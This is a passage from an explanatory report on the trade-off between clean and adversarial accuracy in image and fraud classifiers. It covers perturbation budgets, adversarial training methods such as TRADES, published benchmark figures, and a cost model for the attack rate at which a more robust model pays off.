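# Choosing how robust to make a classifier: weighing the likelihood of attack against the cost of natural errors

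## What is being chosen, and what is it traded against?

A traffic-sign classifier in a car takes an image from the camera and outputs the kind of sign it shows, such as a stop sign or a 25 mph limit. Suppose a supplier offers a carmaker two versions. The standard version gets 2 of every 100 ordinary signs wrong, and the robust version gets 5 wrong. When an attacker alters the image to cause a mistake, within limits the supplier states, the standard version gets 90 of every 100 signs wrong and the robust version gets 40 wrong. (These figures are made up, but real measurements follow the same pattern.) The carmaker can install only one. If it chooses the robust version, it gets more resistance to manipulation but also more mistakes on ordinary signs, whether or not anyone ever attacks.

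A bank that screens card payments with a fraud filter faces the same choice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes attackers who fool such a filter into passing fraudulent charges. A filter that resists them better will usually make more mistakes on everyone else's payments.

A *natural error* is a wrong output on an input that nobody has manipulated, and clean accuracy is one minus the natural error rate. An *adversarial error* is a wrong output on an input that an attacker has altered to cause it, and robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial error rate under a stated attack. The two error rates of the model in use make up its *operating point*. The standard sign classifier has a natural error rate of 2% and an adversarial error rate of 90%, while the robust one has rates of 5% and 40%.

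Neither version is better on both rates, so more testing will not settle the choice. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the general case in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. An organisation can discard any model that is worse than another on one rate and no better on the other. Among the remaining models, there is in most cases no mathematically best trade-off, so the organisation has to decide what to prioritise. The taxonomy does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends too much on the application.

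### What the attacker can change

The altered signs are *adversarial examples*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines these as inputs designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. The paper is a guide to testing defences, written because other researchers kept breaking published ones soon after they appeared. Such attacks are older than modern neural networks, and Vassilev and colleagues trace those on spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to compute adversarial examples efficiently.

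No classifier can withstand every manipulation, since an attacker with no limits could replace the stop sign with a picture of a cow. So a defender needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The fraud filter's attacker wants fraudulent payments to go through and has no interest in getting honest ones blocked, so the only error that matters is classifying fraud as honest. He can choose the amount, the hour and the shop, but he cannot rewrite the cardholder's past purchases. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that he understands how the defence works, because the defender can't count on keeping it secret.

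For images, researchers usually reduce the "can change" part to one number, the *perturbation budget* or epsilon (ε), which is the largest change they assume the attacker can make to an input. The most common value is 8/255. A digital image stores each pixel as three brightness values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3.1% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

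The change to each value is hard to see, but the attacker can change every value at once and independently, and even a tiny image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With 17 options for each value, the attacker can make about 10^3,780 versions of a single picture. The classifier counts as robust on that picture only if it classifies all of them correctly.

A sticker on a stop sign changes a small part of the image by a lot. A black patch on white lettering can change pixel values by up to 255, while a budget of 8/255 allows a change of only 8. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and a carmaker can learn almost nothing about that attack from a supplier's robust accuracy at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are highly limited and do not match real threats well. They still defend them because the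 definition is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. On that view, passing the test proves little about robustness to those attackers.

Even for the bad sign, though, the figures describe the classifier and not the whole car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on the sign readers of four commercial car models. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method and car, and worked every time in the other two. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. One likely reason for the gap is that commercial systems tend to keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to fool the classifier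 throughout the approach. The attackers in this test had no access to the cars' software and designed their stickers on publicly available models. A better-informed attacker might do better, but when the study allowed for the memory effect, the success rate of some earlier attacks fell to 6.6% or less even with full knowledge of the model. A carmaker that based its decision directly on the classifier's 90% and 40% would probably overstate the benefit of the robust version.

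### How adversarial training works

The usual way to make the robust version is *adversarial training*. Most later work builds on the form of it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The paper's main example is CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where the attacker can change each colour value of a pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

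Ordinary training shows the network an image with its correct label and computes the *loss*, a number that is larger the more wrong the output is. Then it adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. Adversarial training puts a search in front of that adjustment:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
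3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that makes things worse. If it has gone more than 8 from the original, pull it back to 8.
4. Repeat until the image has taken seven such steps.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, with the label of the original one.

Each training update changes the network slightly, so the search for the worst allowed change to an image has to start again the next time that image comes up. Mathematically, this is a min-max problem, in which the aim is to find the weights that minimise the average, over all images, of the highest loss that any allowed change can produce.

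The search only approximates "highest", so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against an attacker who took seven steps and 45.8% against one who took twenty. This is why the definition above includes the words "under a stated attack". The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained only on unaltered images.

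The search also adds seven gradient computations to each weight update, so training the same network takes about eight times as much computation. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks requires a much larger network as well. Raff and colleagues put the total at 100 to over 1,000 times the computation needed for a conventional model.

Engineers do not have to train on altered images alone. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, write the objective of most leading methods as a weighted sum:

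training loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × loss under attack

The weight λ (lambda) is the *regularization strength*. At λ = 0 the second term vanishes and what remains is standard training. At λ = 1 the network learns from altered images only, which is the usual setting for Mądry and colleagues' method. It may sound as if ordinary images then count for nothing, but that is not quite right. The unaltered image is itself one of the allowed versions, so the highest loss within the budget can never be lower than the ordinary loss, and pushing down the one puts a ceiling on the other. (A popular variant called TRADES keeps the ordinary loss and replaces the second term with a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the original and the altered image. Its weight often goes by the name beta.)

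Setting λ to the probability of an attack, say 0.01 if one input in a hundred is hostile, has two problems. The loss is a training signal and does not measure how much harm an error does. Also, the effect of λ does not seem to be proportional to its value. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of network at values of λ from 0 to 1 and compared statistics of its internal signals. The statistics at λ = 0 were clearly different from all the others, even those at 0.1, while those at non-zero values largely overlapped. These statistics do not measure error rates, but they are a reason not to treat 0.1 as a tenth of the way to a robust model. The only safe course is to train the model and measure its operating point.

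### The training budget and the tested budget

Epsilon can refer to either the training budget or the tested budget. The training budget limits the search for adversarial examples during training. It is a tuning choice, like λ or the size of the network, and engineers may set it to whatever gives the best operating point. The tested budget limits the attacker in the evaluation, and choosing it means claiming that nobody who matters will change an input by more than this. If that claim is false, the robust accuracy on the data sheet does not apply. If the tested budget is far too generous, the buyer accepts more natural errors for protection against attackers who do not exist.

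Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) note in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that the training budget and the tested budget need not be equal, though researchers typically make them so. In their experiments, they fix the tested budget and tune the training budget along with the other settings. As an extra check, Mądry and colleagues trained at one budget and tested at many. At or below the training budget, the networks did as well or better. On their other dataset, images of handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply soon after the tested budget passed the training budget. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to plot attack success against the budget, up to the point where every attack succeeds, instead of reporting a single value.

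Gerlach and colleagues say that, as far as they know, researchers on decision trees have chosen the attack budget they test "arbitrarily for each dataset". They instead train an ordinary random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and look for the budget at which an attacker can overturn about a tenth of its correct predictions. They keep the target that low partly because detectors are likely to flag larger changes. This procedure is an improvement because it is repeatable. But on their payment fraud dataset, deeper trees led to smaller budgets. A fraudster's abilities don't depend on the depth of the bank's trees, so a budget found this way measures how vulnerable the defender's model is rather than what an attacker can do.

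*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also uses different attack budgets, 8/255 for networks adversarially trained from the start and 2/255 for the others, to make the comparison clear. That is reasonable in an experiment on compression, but it would be misleading on a data sheet, where a buyer would naturally assume both figures were measured against the same attacker.

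### Who chooses today

Researchers mostly choose the budget by precedent. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) adopts 8/255 as one of the common settings of earlier work. *SORA* (2026), on a faster form of adversarial training, uses 8/255 on all its datasets but one, "similar to all previous works". The exception is a set of grayscale medical images, where it uses 3/255 so that the changes stay invisible and do not alter what the image really shows. *QShield* (2026) also considers visibility, weighing it against the strength of the attack to set the budget for each dataset. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) labels 8/255 "Medium" on a scale that runs from 2/255 to 32/255. Wang, Chen and colleagues observe that researchers typically leave λ at a default too.

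Researchers have decent reasons to use standard settings. They can only compare methods if everyone tests at the same setting, and each new value of λ requires another expensive training run. Wang, Chen and colleagues avoid the extra runs by making λ an input to one trained network, so that a user can adjust it afterwards, and they report results similar to or better than those of separately trained networks. Problems arise when a company adopts a research model along with its settings. Whether a person would notice the change is a sensible question for a photograph. It matters much less for a payment, which no person may ever look at, or for a sticker on a road sign, which everybody can see and most drivers would ignore.

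The evidence on companies is thinner and older. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), an interview study, found only six organisations ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large companies or government bodies. Raff and colleagues give the sample as 28 companies. Some respondents expected their cloud provider to handle robustness, and many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in common software libraries were already secure against manipulation. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the amount of defence in place depended on whether an organisation had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. So at least some organisations were responding to the likelihood of attack. But both studies cover machine learning security in general, and neither shows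 anyone choosing ε or λ with that likelihood in mind.

A company that does choose deliberately needs to record its reasons. It could do so in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Common practice alone would not be enough to justify choosing 8/255.

Carlini and colleagues write that if an actual attack is very unlikely and an error on an adversarial input would do little harm, it may be unacceptable to give up any clean accuracy. Both conditions must hold, and each of the two examples here fails one. Attackers probe the bank's fraud filter because there is money in it, even if a single bad payment costs little. Carlini and colleagues remark that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, but a missed stop sign can kill someone. The rule therefore allows some loss of clean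 accuracy in both cases, but deciding how much to accept requires estimating how often attacks occur and how much harm each kind of error does.

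## How much natural accuracy is lost as robustness rises?

*SORA* (2026) compares sixteen ways of training the same small image classifier on CIFAR-10, with each version attacked using a perturbation budget of 8/255. After ordinary training, the network classified 92.94% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training with a ten-step search raised accuracy on attacked images to 46.15% but lowered it on unaltered images to 79.37%, a loss of about one image in seven.

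The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes, the same change in training cut clean accuracy from 73.89% to 53.57% and raised robust accuracy only to 22.88%. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, clean accuracy fell from 88.20% to 77.62% and robust accuracy rose from under 1% to 50.70%. A carmaker therefore can't estimate this loss for its sign classifier from published results on other kinds of images.

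### Why resistance costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explain the loss with a toy problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input is equally likely to belong to class A or class B. It has one reliable feature, which indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a noisy number that averages slightly above zero for class A and slightly below zero for class B.

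Suppose, for illustration, that the two averages are +0.1 and −0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature then gives the right class 54% of the time. Averaging 900 weak features gives the right class 99.87% of the time, because most of the noise cancels out. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will rely on the weak features, because together they are more accurate than the reliable one.

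If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2, he can move the weak features of a class A input from an average of +0.1 to −0.1. The accuracy of the classifier that relies on them then falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than the first classifier's, but its robust accuracy is about 95 points higher.

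No classifier can have both near-perfect natural accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data. After the attack, 95% of class A inputs have a reliable feature that points to A and weak features that look like B. Among ordinary class B inputs, 5% look exactly the same, because their reliable feature is wrong. If a classifier answers "A" on some share of these mixed inputs, it gains 19 points of accuracy on attacked A inputs for each point of error it adds on ordinary B inputs (95 divided by 5), and no other kind of input has a better ratio. So a classifier with a natural error rate of 1% can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

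This proves that the loss can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs or payments. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, give a more hopeful result for two-class problems. They compare the classifier that makes the fewest natural errors with the one that makes the fewest errors against an attacker with budget ε, without restricting the form of either. Under mild conditions on the data, the boundaries of the two classifiers lie within a constant times √ε of each other, or within a constant times ε if the first boundary is smooth, so they converge as the budget shrinks to zero.

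The counting argument above applies to classifiers of any form, although Morris and colleagues present earlier results, including that of Tsipras and colleagues, as limits on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that robustness conflicts with simplicity, so a rich enough classifier might avoid the loss. The size of the attacker's budget is a better way to reconcile the two results. In the toy problem, the budget of 0.2 is exactly the gap between the two classes on every weak feature, so the attacker can erase all the information those features carry. The theorem is most informative when the budget is small compared with the differences between classes.

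The theorem may constrain the boundary very little for real images at 8/255. In the smooth case, its constant grows in proportion to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying that by 8/255 gives about 96, but two images can differ by at most 1 in any pixel value on this scale. The theorem therefore allows the boundary to be anywhere unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. It also limits only the distance between boundaries, while the number of extra natural errors depends on how many inputs fall between them.

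The finite-data version of the theorem requires at least (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images, and the training set has 50,000. That many examples is sufficient for the proof, but real images may need far fewer. Neither result shows whether the 13 points lost in the *SORA* tests are inherent.

Experiments suggest that present methods cause at least part of the loss. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) gives results for the same method on a small network and a larger one, under the same attack budget. The larger network did better on both measures, with 86.76% clean and 54.97% robust accuracy, compared with 82.63% and 51.00% for the small one.

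RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard attack, showed the same pattern in earlier years. In 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, reported about 94% clean and 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is roughly the clean accuracy of the small unprotected network in the *SORA* tests. They used a very large network and a great deal of artificially generated training data, which reduced natural errors but required more computing. An equally large network without protection would still have made fewer natural errors.

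Researchers disagree about what present methods get wrong. The common view is that networks don't learn the hardest altered images well enough and end up with overcomplicated boundaries. *Failure Cases* instead concludes that adversarial training makes networks too insensitive to changes in the altered images that fool them, which leaves the boundary in a poor place. The paper measured how much a network's class scores change when an attacker alters an image. After ordinary training, the scores changed more for images that fooled the network than for images that did not. After adversarial training, they changed less.

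Their remedy is an extra training term that makes the scores change steadily along the path from the original to the altered image. Adding it to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. This is better evidence for the remedy than for the diagnosis, because an image close to the boundary needs only a small change in scores to cross it. The small changes could therefore result from a badly placed boundary rather than cause it.

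### Natural error plus boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) developed TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that the previous section mentioned, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from a simple split:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is another name for the adversarial error rate. It includes every image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, because an attacker may leave an image unchanged. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that some allowed change would move across the boundary into another class.

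In the *SORA* tests, the unprotected network misclassified 7% of images without an attack (natural error), and the attacker could make it misclassify the other 93% (boundary error). With TRADES, natural error rose to about 22% and boundary error fell to 32%, for a total of 54%.

The two terms of the TRADES training loss match this split. The ordinary loss targets natural error, and the penalty on differences between the network's outputs targets boundary error. The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so a network can satisfy it perfectly by giving the same answer to everything. The ordinary loss prevents this, and β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. (Zhang and colleagues write this weight as 1/λ, so their λ runs in the opposite direction to the λ in the previous section.) The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is β = 6. This value can't be read directly as a probability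 of attack, as the next section explains.

On PathMNIST, training with β = 6 failed for one type of network, whose clean and robust accuracy were both 18.64% in every run. Other failed networks in the same study had exactly this score, and *SORA* explains that some of them predicted the most common class every time. Such a classifier has no boundary error, since no attack can change its answer, but it is useless. A different network of similar size reached 75.25% clean and 48.28% robust accuracy with the same β.

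Raising the weight on smoothness can also lower both natural and robust accuracy. ELLE, a fast training method, uses a penalty to keep the loss close to a straight line around each image. When *SORA* raised the penalty's weight from 1,000 to 20,000 on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell from 83.74% to 73.52% and robust accuracy from 45.10% to 39.52%. On PathMNIST, however, both were higher at a weight of 4,000 than at 1,000.

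### What the measurements show

The models worth considering form a *frontier*, the set of available models for which neither error rate can be lowered without raising the other. The *exchange ratio* for moving along the frontier to a more robust model is the rise in the natural error rate divided by the fall in the adversarial error rate. At a ratio of 0.5, natural error rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point of adversarial error avoided.

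The table shows five of the sixteen versions of the CIFAR-10 network from *SORA*, all tested against the same attacks at 8/255. The exchange ratios use the figures for AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks that needs no tuning.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ten-step attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Exchange ratio from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.94% | 0.00% | 0.00% | |
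| ATAS, a fast one-step method | 87.25% | 41.91% | 37.25% | 0.15 |
| Two-step adversarial training | 83.78% | 46.86% | 42.30% | 0.69 |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 79.37% | 50.60% | 46.15% | 1.15 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 78.45% | 50.88% | 46.50% | 2.6 |

The first 37 points of robust accuracy reduce clean accuracy by less than six points, and the next nine reduce it by almost nine more. The loss per point of robust accuracy therefore differs at each step, and a reader who compares only the first row with the last will miss the range where the loss is small.

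A second sweep in the same study shows a similar pattern. It compared versions of the SORA method trained with three different upper limits on the attack step size, all tested at 8/255. Moving from the smallest limit to the middle one lowered clean accuracy from 83.97% to 79.84% and raised accuracy against the ten-step attack from 45.70% to 48.70%. The next increase lowered clean accuracy by another four points and raised accuracy against the attack by 0.66 points, so the clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained rose from about 1.4 points to about 6.

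*Failure Cases* gives a more extreme example with ReBAT, a method that treats training as a game between the trainer and the attacker and tries to keep them in balance. ReBAT can optionally strengthen the attacker by raising the training budget from 8/255 to 10/255 in the later part of training. At a tested budget of 8/255, ReBAT had 82.09% clean accuracy and 50.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack without this option, and 77.57% and 50.91% with it. The stronger attacker therefore lost 4.52 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.19 points of robust accuracy, an exchange ratio of about 24.

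The ratio of 24 is unreliable because the gain in robust accuracy is so small. It comes from the point in training when each network did best against a twenty-step attack. At the end of training, the network trained against the stronger attacker had 78.82% clean and 51.09% robust accuracy, and the other had 82.05% and 50.70%, which gives a ratio of about 8. Either way, training against the stronger attacker lost much more clean accuracy than it gained in robust accuracy.

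### Models trained at different budgets

*SORA* also reports results for its method at four training budgets. Clean accuracy was 87.85% at 4/255, 79.90% at 8/255, 72.18% at 12/255 and 67.66% at 16/255. Robust accuracy against a ten-step attack was 66.86%, 48.64%, 37.32% and 27.12%, respectively.

These figures probably come from attacking each network with the budget it was trained against. If every network had faced the same attack, they would mean that training against stronger attackers makes a network less robust as well as less accurate. Another test in the study supports the first explanation. When the researchers attacked the network trained at 8/255 with budgets from 3/255 to 17/255, its accuracy fell from 68.97% to 14.17%. At 4/255 it would have scored about 66%, close to the 66.86% of the network trained at 4/255. That would be a strange coincidence if the 66.86% came from an attack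 at 8/255.

The two tests together allow a rough but fair comparison. The last column below gives the estimated accuracy of the network trained at 8/255, interpolated linearly between the budgets at which the researchers tested it. The same method gives 48.7% at 8/255, close to the measured 48.64%.

| Attacker's budget | Network trained at that budget: clean / robust | Network trained at 8/255: clean / robust |
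|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / about 66% |
| 12/255 | 72.2% / 37.3% | 79.9% / about 32% |
| 16/255 | 67.7% / 27.1% | 79.9% / about 18% |

If the attacker can change each value by only 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 has lower robust accuracy than the one trained at 4/255, and its clean accuracy is eight points lower. Against an attacker with a budget of 12/255, training at 12/255 raises robust accuracy by about five points and lowers clean accuracy by almost eight. Placing the network trained at 4/255 on a frontier for an 8/255 attacker would require testing it against attacks at 8/255.

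### Giving each image its own budget

Standard adversarial training uses the same budget for every image, although some images lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. MMA (2020) aims to increase each image's distance from the boundary by adapting the budget to that image. GAIRAT and MAIL instead give more weight to images near the boundary.

*Failure Cases* lists results for MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL on the same type of network at 8/255. MMA had 85.50% clean accuracy and 37.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. GAIRAT had 78.70% and 37.70%, and MAIL had 79.50% and 39.60%. Ordinary adversarial training, with the network's weights averaged during training, had 83.50% and 49.89%. It beat GAIRAT and MAIL, which give more weight to images near the boundary, on both measures. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, MMA gained two points of clean accuracy but lost almost 13 points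 of robust accuracy, which could suit someone who expects very few attacks. But ATAS did slightly better than MMA on both measures in the *SORA* tests, though the two methods' results come from different training set-ups.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether the images near the boundary matter. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and picked out the images that it classified correctly but that an attacker could make it misclassify with a budget of only 0.8/255. They then cut the training budget for these images to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitably reduced budget improved clean accuracy. When they cut the budget for all the other images instead, robust accuracy fell sharply.

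Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that full-strength changes to images near the boundary act mostly as noise and complicate the boundary for no benefit. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that an image the network misclassifies at a tenth of the budget would probably never withstand the full budget, so training harder on it wastes effort. Either way, uniform training causes some natural errors that bring no gain in robustness. The test used one dataset and one small network, and its lead author also led *Failure Cases*, so independent confirmation would help.

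All these methods change the training budget. The test budget must stay the same for every image unless the threat model allows it to vary, because an attacker won't use a smaller budget on an image just because it is hard to defend.

### When the right answer changes

A very large budget lets the attacker turn an image into a genuine example of another class. An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale can also turn every image into the same uniform grey. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, no classifier can then have a robust accuracy above 10%, since it must give the same answer to the same grey picture. Training for such a budget only teaches the network to ignore its input.

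With smaller budgets the problem affects only some images. If an attacker repaints a 25 mph sign so that it plainly reads 35 mph, "35" is the right description of the sign, but the test counts it as an error. Training at that budget would push the classifier to answer "25", and it would then make mistakes on real 35 mph signs too. (The carmaker would still need a map or some other source of information to detect the false sign.) The same problem arises whenever the budget is more than half the distance between two images of different classes, because the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where no classifier can be right about both.

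*SORA* cut the budget to 3/255 for grayscale images of kidney cells for this reason, but even the standard budget for colour photographs may be too large for some pictures. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90%, because some attacks produce images that no longer match their original labels. They forecast that ever larger networks would level off at about the same point. If they are right, about ten percentage points of the adversarial error rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from such images rather than from the classifier's mistakes. That would be more than a third of their best network's adversarial error rate of about 26%.

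An evaluator can check this with little effort. She takes a random sample of successful attacks, shows the altered images to people without the original labels, and counts how often their answers match those labels. If they often don't, the perturbation budget is too large or the test needs to leave those images out.

### How to build a frontier for a real decision

To compare its candidates, a carmaker needs to test them all with one attack budget and one kind of attack, both taken from its threat model. The choice of budget can change the ranking. *SORA* tested networks trained at 8/255 against several other budgets. At 3/255, ATAS scored 74.26% and TRADES 69.05%. At 5/255 they were almost level at about 61%, although ATAS had a clean accuracy almost nine points higher. At 17/255, ATAS fell to 6.21% while TRADES still had 20.05%. If the carmaker isn't sure about the budget, it should draw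 one frontier for each plausible value and include unprotected and lightly protected models on all of them.

Weak attacks overstate robust accuracy, and by more for some methods than others. In the table of five methods above, robust accuracy was four to five points lower against AutoAttack than against the ten-step attack. A five-point correction would be far too small for NuAT, another fast method. On a large network, NuAT scored 29.37% against the ten-step attack and 7.13% against AutoAttack, while ten-step adversarial training lost only about five points on the same network.

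One-step attacks are worse still. Networks trained on them can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which they resist the exact attack used in training and almost nothing else. One such network in the *SORA* tests was 38% accurate under a one-step attack at 3/255 and 91% accurate at 5/255, but below 1% accurate under a multi-step attack at both budgets. Accuracy that rises with the attacker's budget is a clear warning that the test is broken.

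AutoAttack is a good minimum test for a plain image classifier, but it is not designed for every defence. *Failure Cases* describes several early defences that cleaned up the input or added randomness before classifying it. Most worked by making the gradient useless to attackers, who follow it to find harmful changes. Those changes still existed, and attackers who adapted to the defence found them. If the carmaker puts a filter in front of its classifier, the test has to attack both together.

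Each figure also needs a margin of error. On a test set of 10,000 images, a measured accuracy of 50% has a 95% margin of about one point either way from the choice of test images alone. Comparing two networks on the same images narrows the margin, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the two ReBAT networks' results differed on 500 of the 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.22 points, more than the measured gain of 0.19 points. The carmaker should therefore keep the result for every image, not only the percentages.

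Detecting a small difference in natural error rates takes a lot of testing. To measure the difference between error rates of 2.0% and 2.2% with a margin of error of 0.2 points, the carmaker would need to test each version on about 40,000 signs, or fewer if both versions classify the same signs. Collecting that many is usually practical because ordinary signs are common. An evaluator should discard a model as worse on both measures only when both gaps exceed their margins of error.

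Accuracy can vary widely between training runs, and published figures are often averages over several runs. *SORA* reports that a large network trained with TRADES on PathMNIST averaged 56.96% clean accuracy, with a spread of 27 points. A company installs one trained network, so the point on its frontier has to come from that exact network.

It also helps to record which attack produced each number. One *SORA* table gives MultiGrad, another fast method, a robust accuracy of 43.33% against the ten-step attack. Another table gives it 48.22% against that attack and 43.33% against AutoAttack, so the first figure was probably copied from the wrong column. The error is harmless in an appendix, but the 4.89-point difference is larger than the whole gain in robust accuracy from two-step to ten-step training.

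## At what attack rate does a more robust model pay?

To compare two operating points, the carmaker can work out what the errors of each would cost on average. The *attack rate*, p, is the share of inputs in use that an attacker has altered. Let c_n be the cost of one natural error and c_a the cost of one adversarial error. A share 1 − p of all inputs is ordinary, and the model gets some of those wrong at its natural error rate. It gets some of the remaining share p wrong at its adversarial error rate. The average cost of errors is therefore:

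expected cost per input = (1 − p) × c_n × natural error rate + p × c_a × adversarial error rate

For example, a standard model might have a natural error rate of 5% and an adversarial error rate of 100%, while a robust model might have rates of 18% and 49%. The robust model's rates are rounded from ReBAT's, with adversarial error measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. The 5% is close to the natural error rate of Mądry and colleagues' unprotected network.

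Suppose a natural error costs $1, an adversarial error costs $10, and attackers alter 1% of inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, 990 are ordinary and 10 are attacks. The standard model makes 49.5 natural errors and gets all ten attacked inputs wrong, costing $149.50. The robust model makes 178.2 natural errors and 4.9 adversarial ones, costing $227.20, so the standard model is cheaper. If attackers alter 5% of inputs, the robust model is cheaper, at $416 per 1,000 inputs compared with $547.50 for the standard model.

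### The break-even attack rate

Moving to the robust model adds natural errors on the ordinary inputs and removes adversarial errors on the attacked ones. The move pays when the saving is larger than the added cost:

p × c_a × fall in adversarial error rate > (1 − p) × c_n × rise in natural error rate

The *cost ratio*, k, is c_a divided by c_n. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × c_n × the fall in the adversarial error rate leaves the exchange ratio on the right:

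k × p / (1 − p) > exchange ratio

The odds that an input is an attack are p / (1 − p), or 1 to 99 at an attack rate of 1%. Multiplying these odds by k gives the *weighted attack odds*. The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the carmaker can apply it without estimating either cost separately.

The *break-even attack rate* is the rate at which the two sides are equal. Solving for p gives:

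break-even attack rate = exchange ratio / (k + exchange ratio)

In the example, the natural error rate rises by 13 points and the adversarial error rate falls by 51, so the exchange ratio is 13/51, or about 0.255.

| Cost ratio k | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.25% |

Someone who knows the attack rate better than the harm each kind of error does can work out how large k must be for the robust model to be the better choice. At an attack rate of 1%, a million inputs contain 990,000 ordinary ones, on which the robust model makes 128,700 extra errors, and 10,000 attacks, on which it makes 5,100 fewer. It adds about 25 natural errors for each adversarial error it removes, so it is the better choice only if one adversarial error does more harm than about 25 natural ones.

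The break-even attack rate depends as much on the exchange ratio as on k. Of the two made-up sign classifiers at the start of this report, one had a natural error rate of 2% and an adversarial error rate of 90%, and the other had rates of 5% and 40%. Their exchange ratio is 0.06, so the break-even attack rate for k = 1 is under 6%.

Carlini and colleagues warn about giving up clean accuracy when attacks are rare and do little harm, and the rule sets a limit on how much to give up. With k = 1 and an attack rate of 0.1%, a model that removes 51 points of adversarial error can add at most 0.05 points of natural error before it does more harm than good. A more robust model can still be worthwhile at a low attack rate if k is high enough, because the limit depends on the product of k and the odds of attack.

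With k = 1, the expected cost is the overall share of wrong outputs. The game-theoretic study *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) uses one minus this share, the share of correct outputs when attackers alter some fraction of the inputs.

All these figures use adversarial error rates measured against an attacker who knows the model completely. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, while attackers with full knowledge always succeeded. If attacks on the standard model succeed 33% of the time, its adversarial error rate is about 36%, made up of the 5% it gets wrong anyway and a third of the rest. The robust model gets 18% wrong even if it stops every attack, so it lowers adversarial error by at most 18 points, and the exchange ratio is at least 0.7. For k = 10, the break-even attack rate rises from 2.5% to at least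 6.6%.

Worst-case error rates therefore bias the comparison towards the robust model. A company that cannot keep its model secret should still use these rates. A company with good reason to expect only poorly informed attackers should also test both models against such attackers.

### The model of Raff and colleagues

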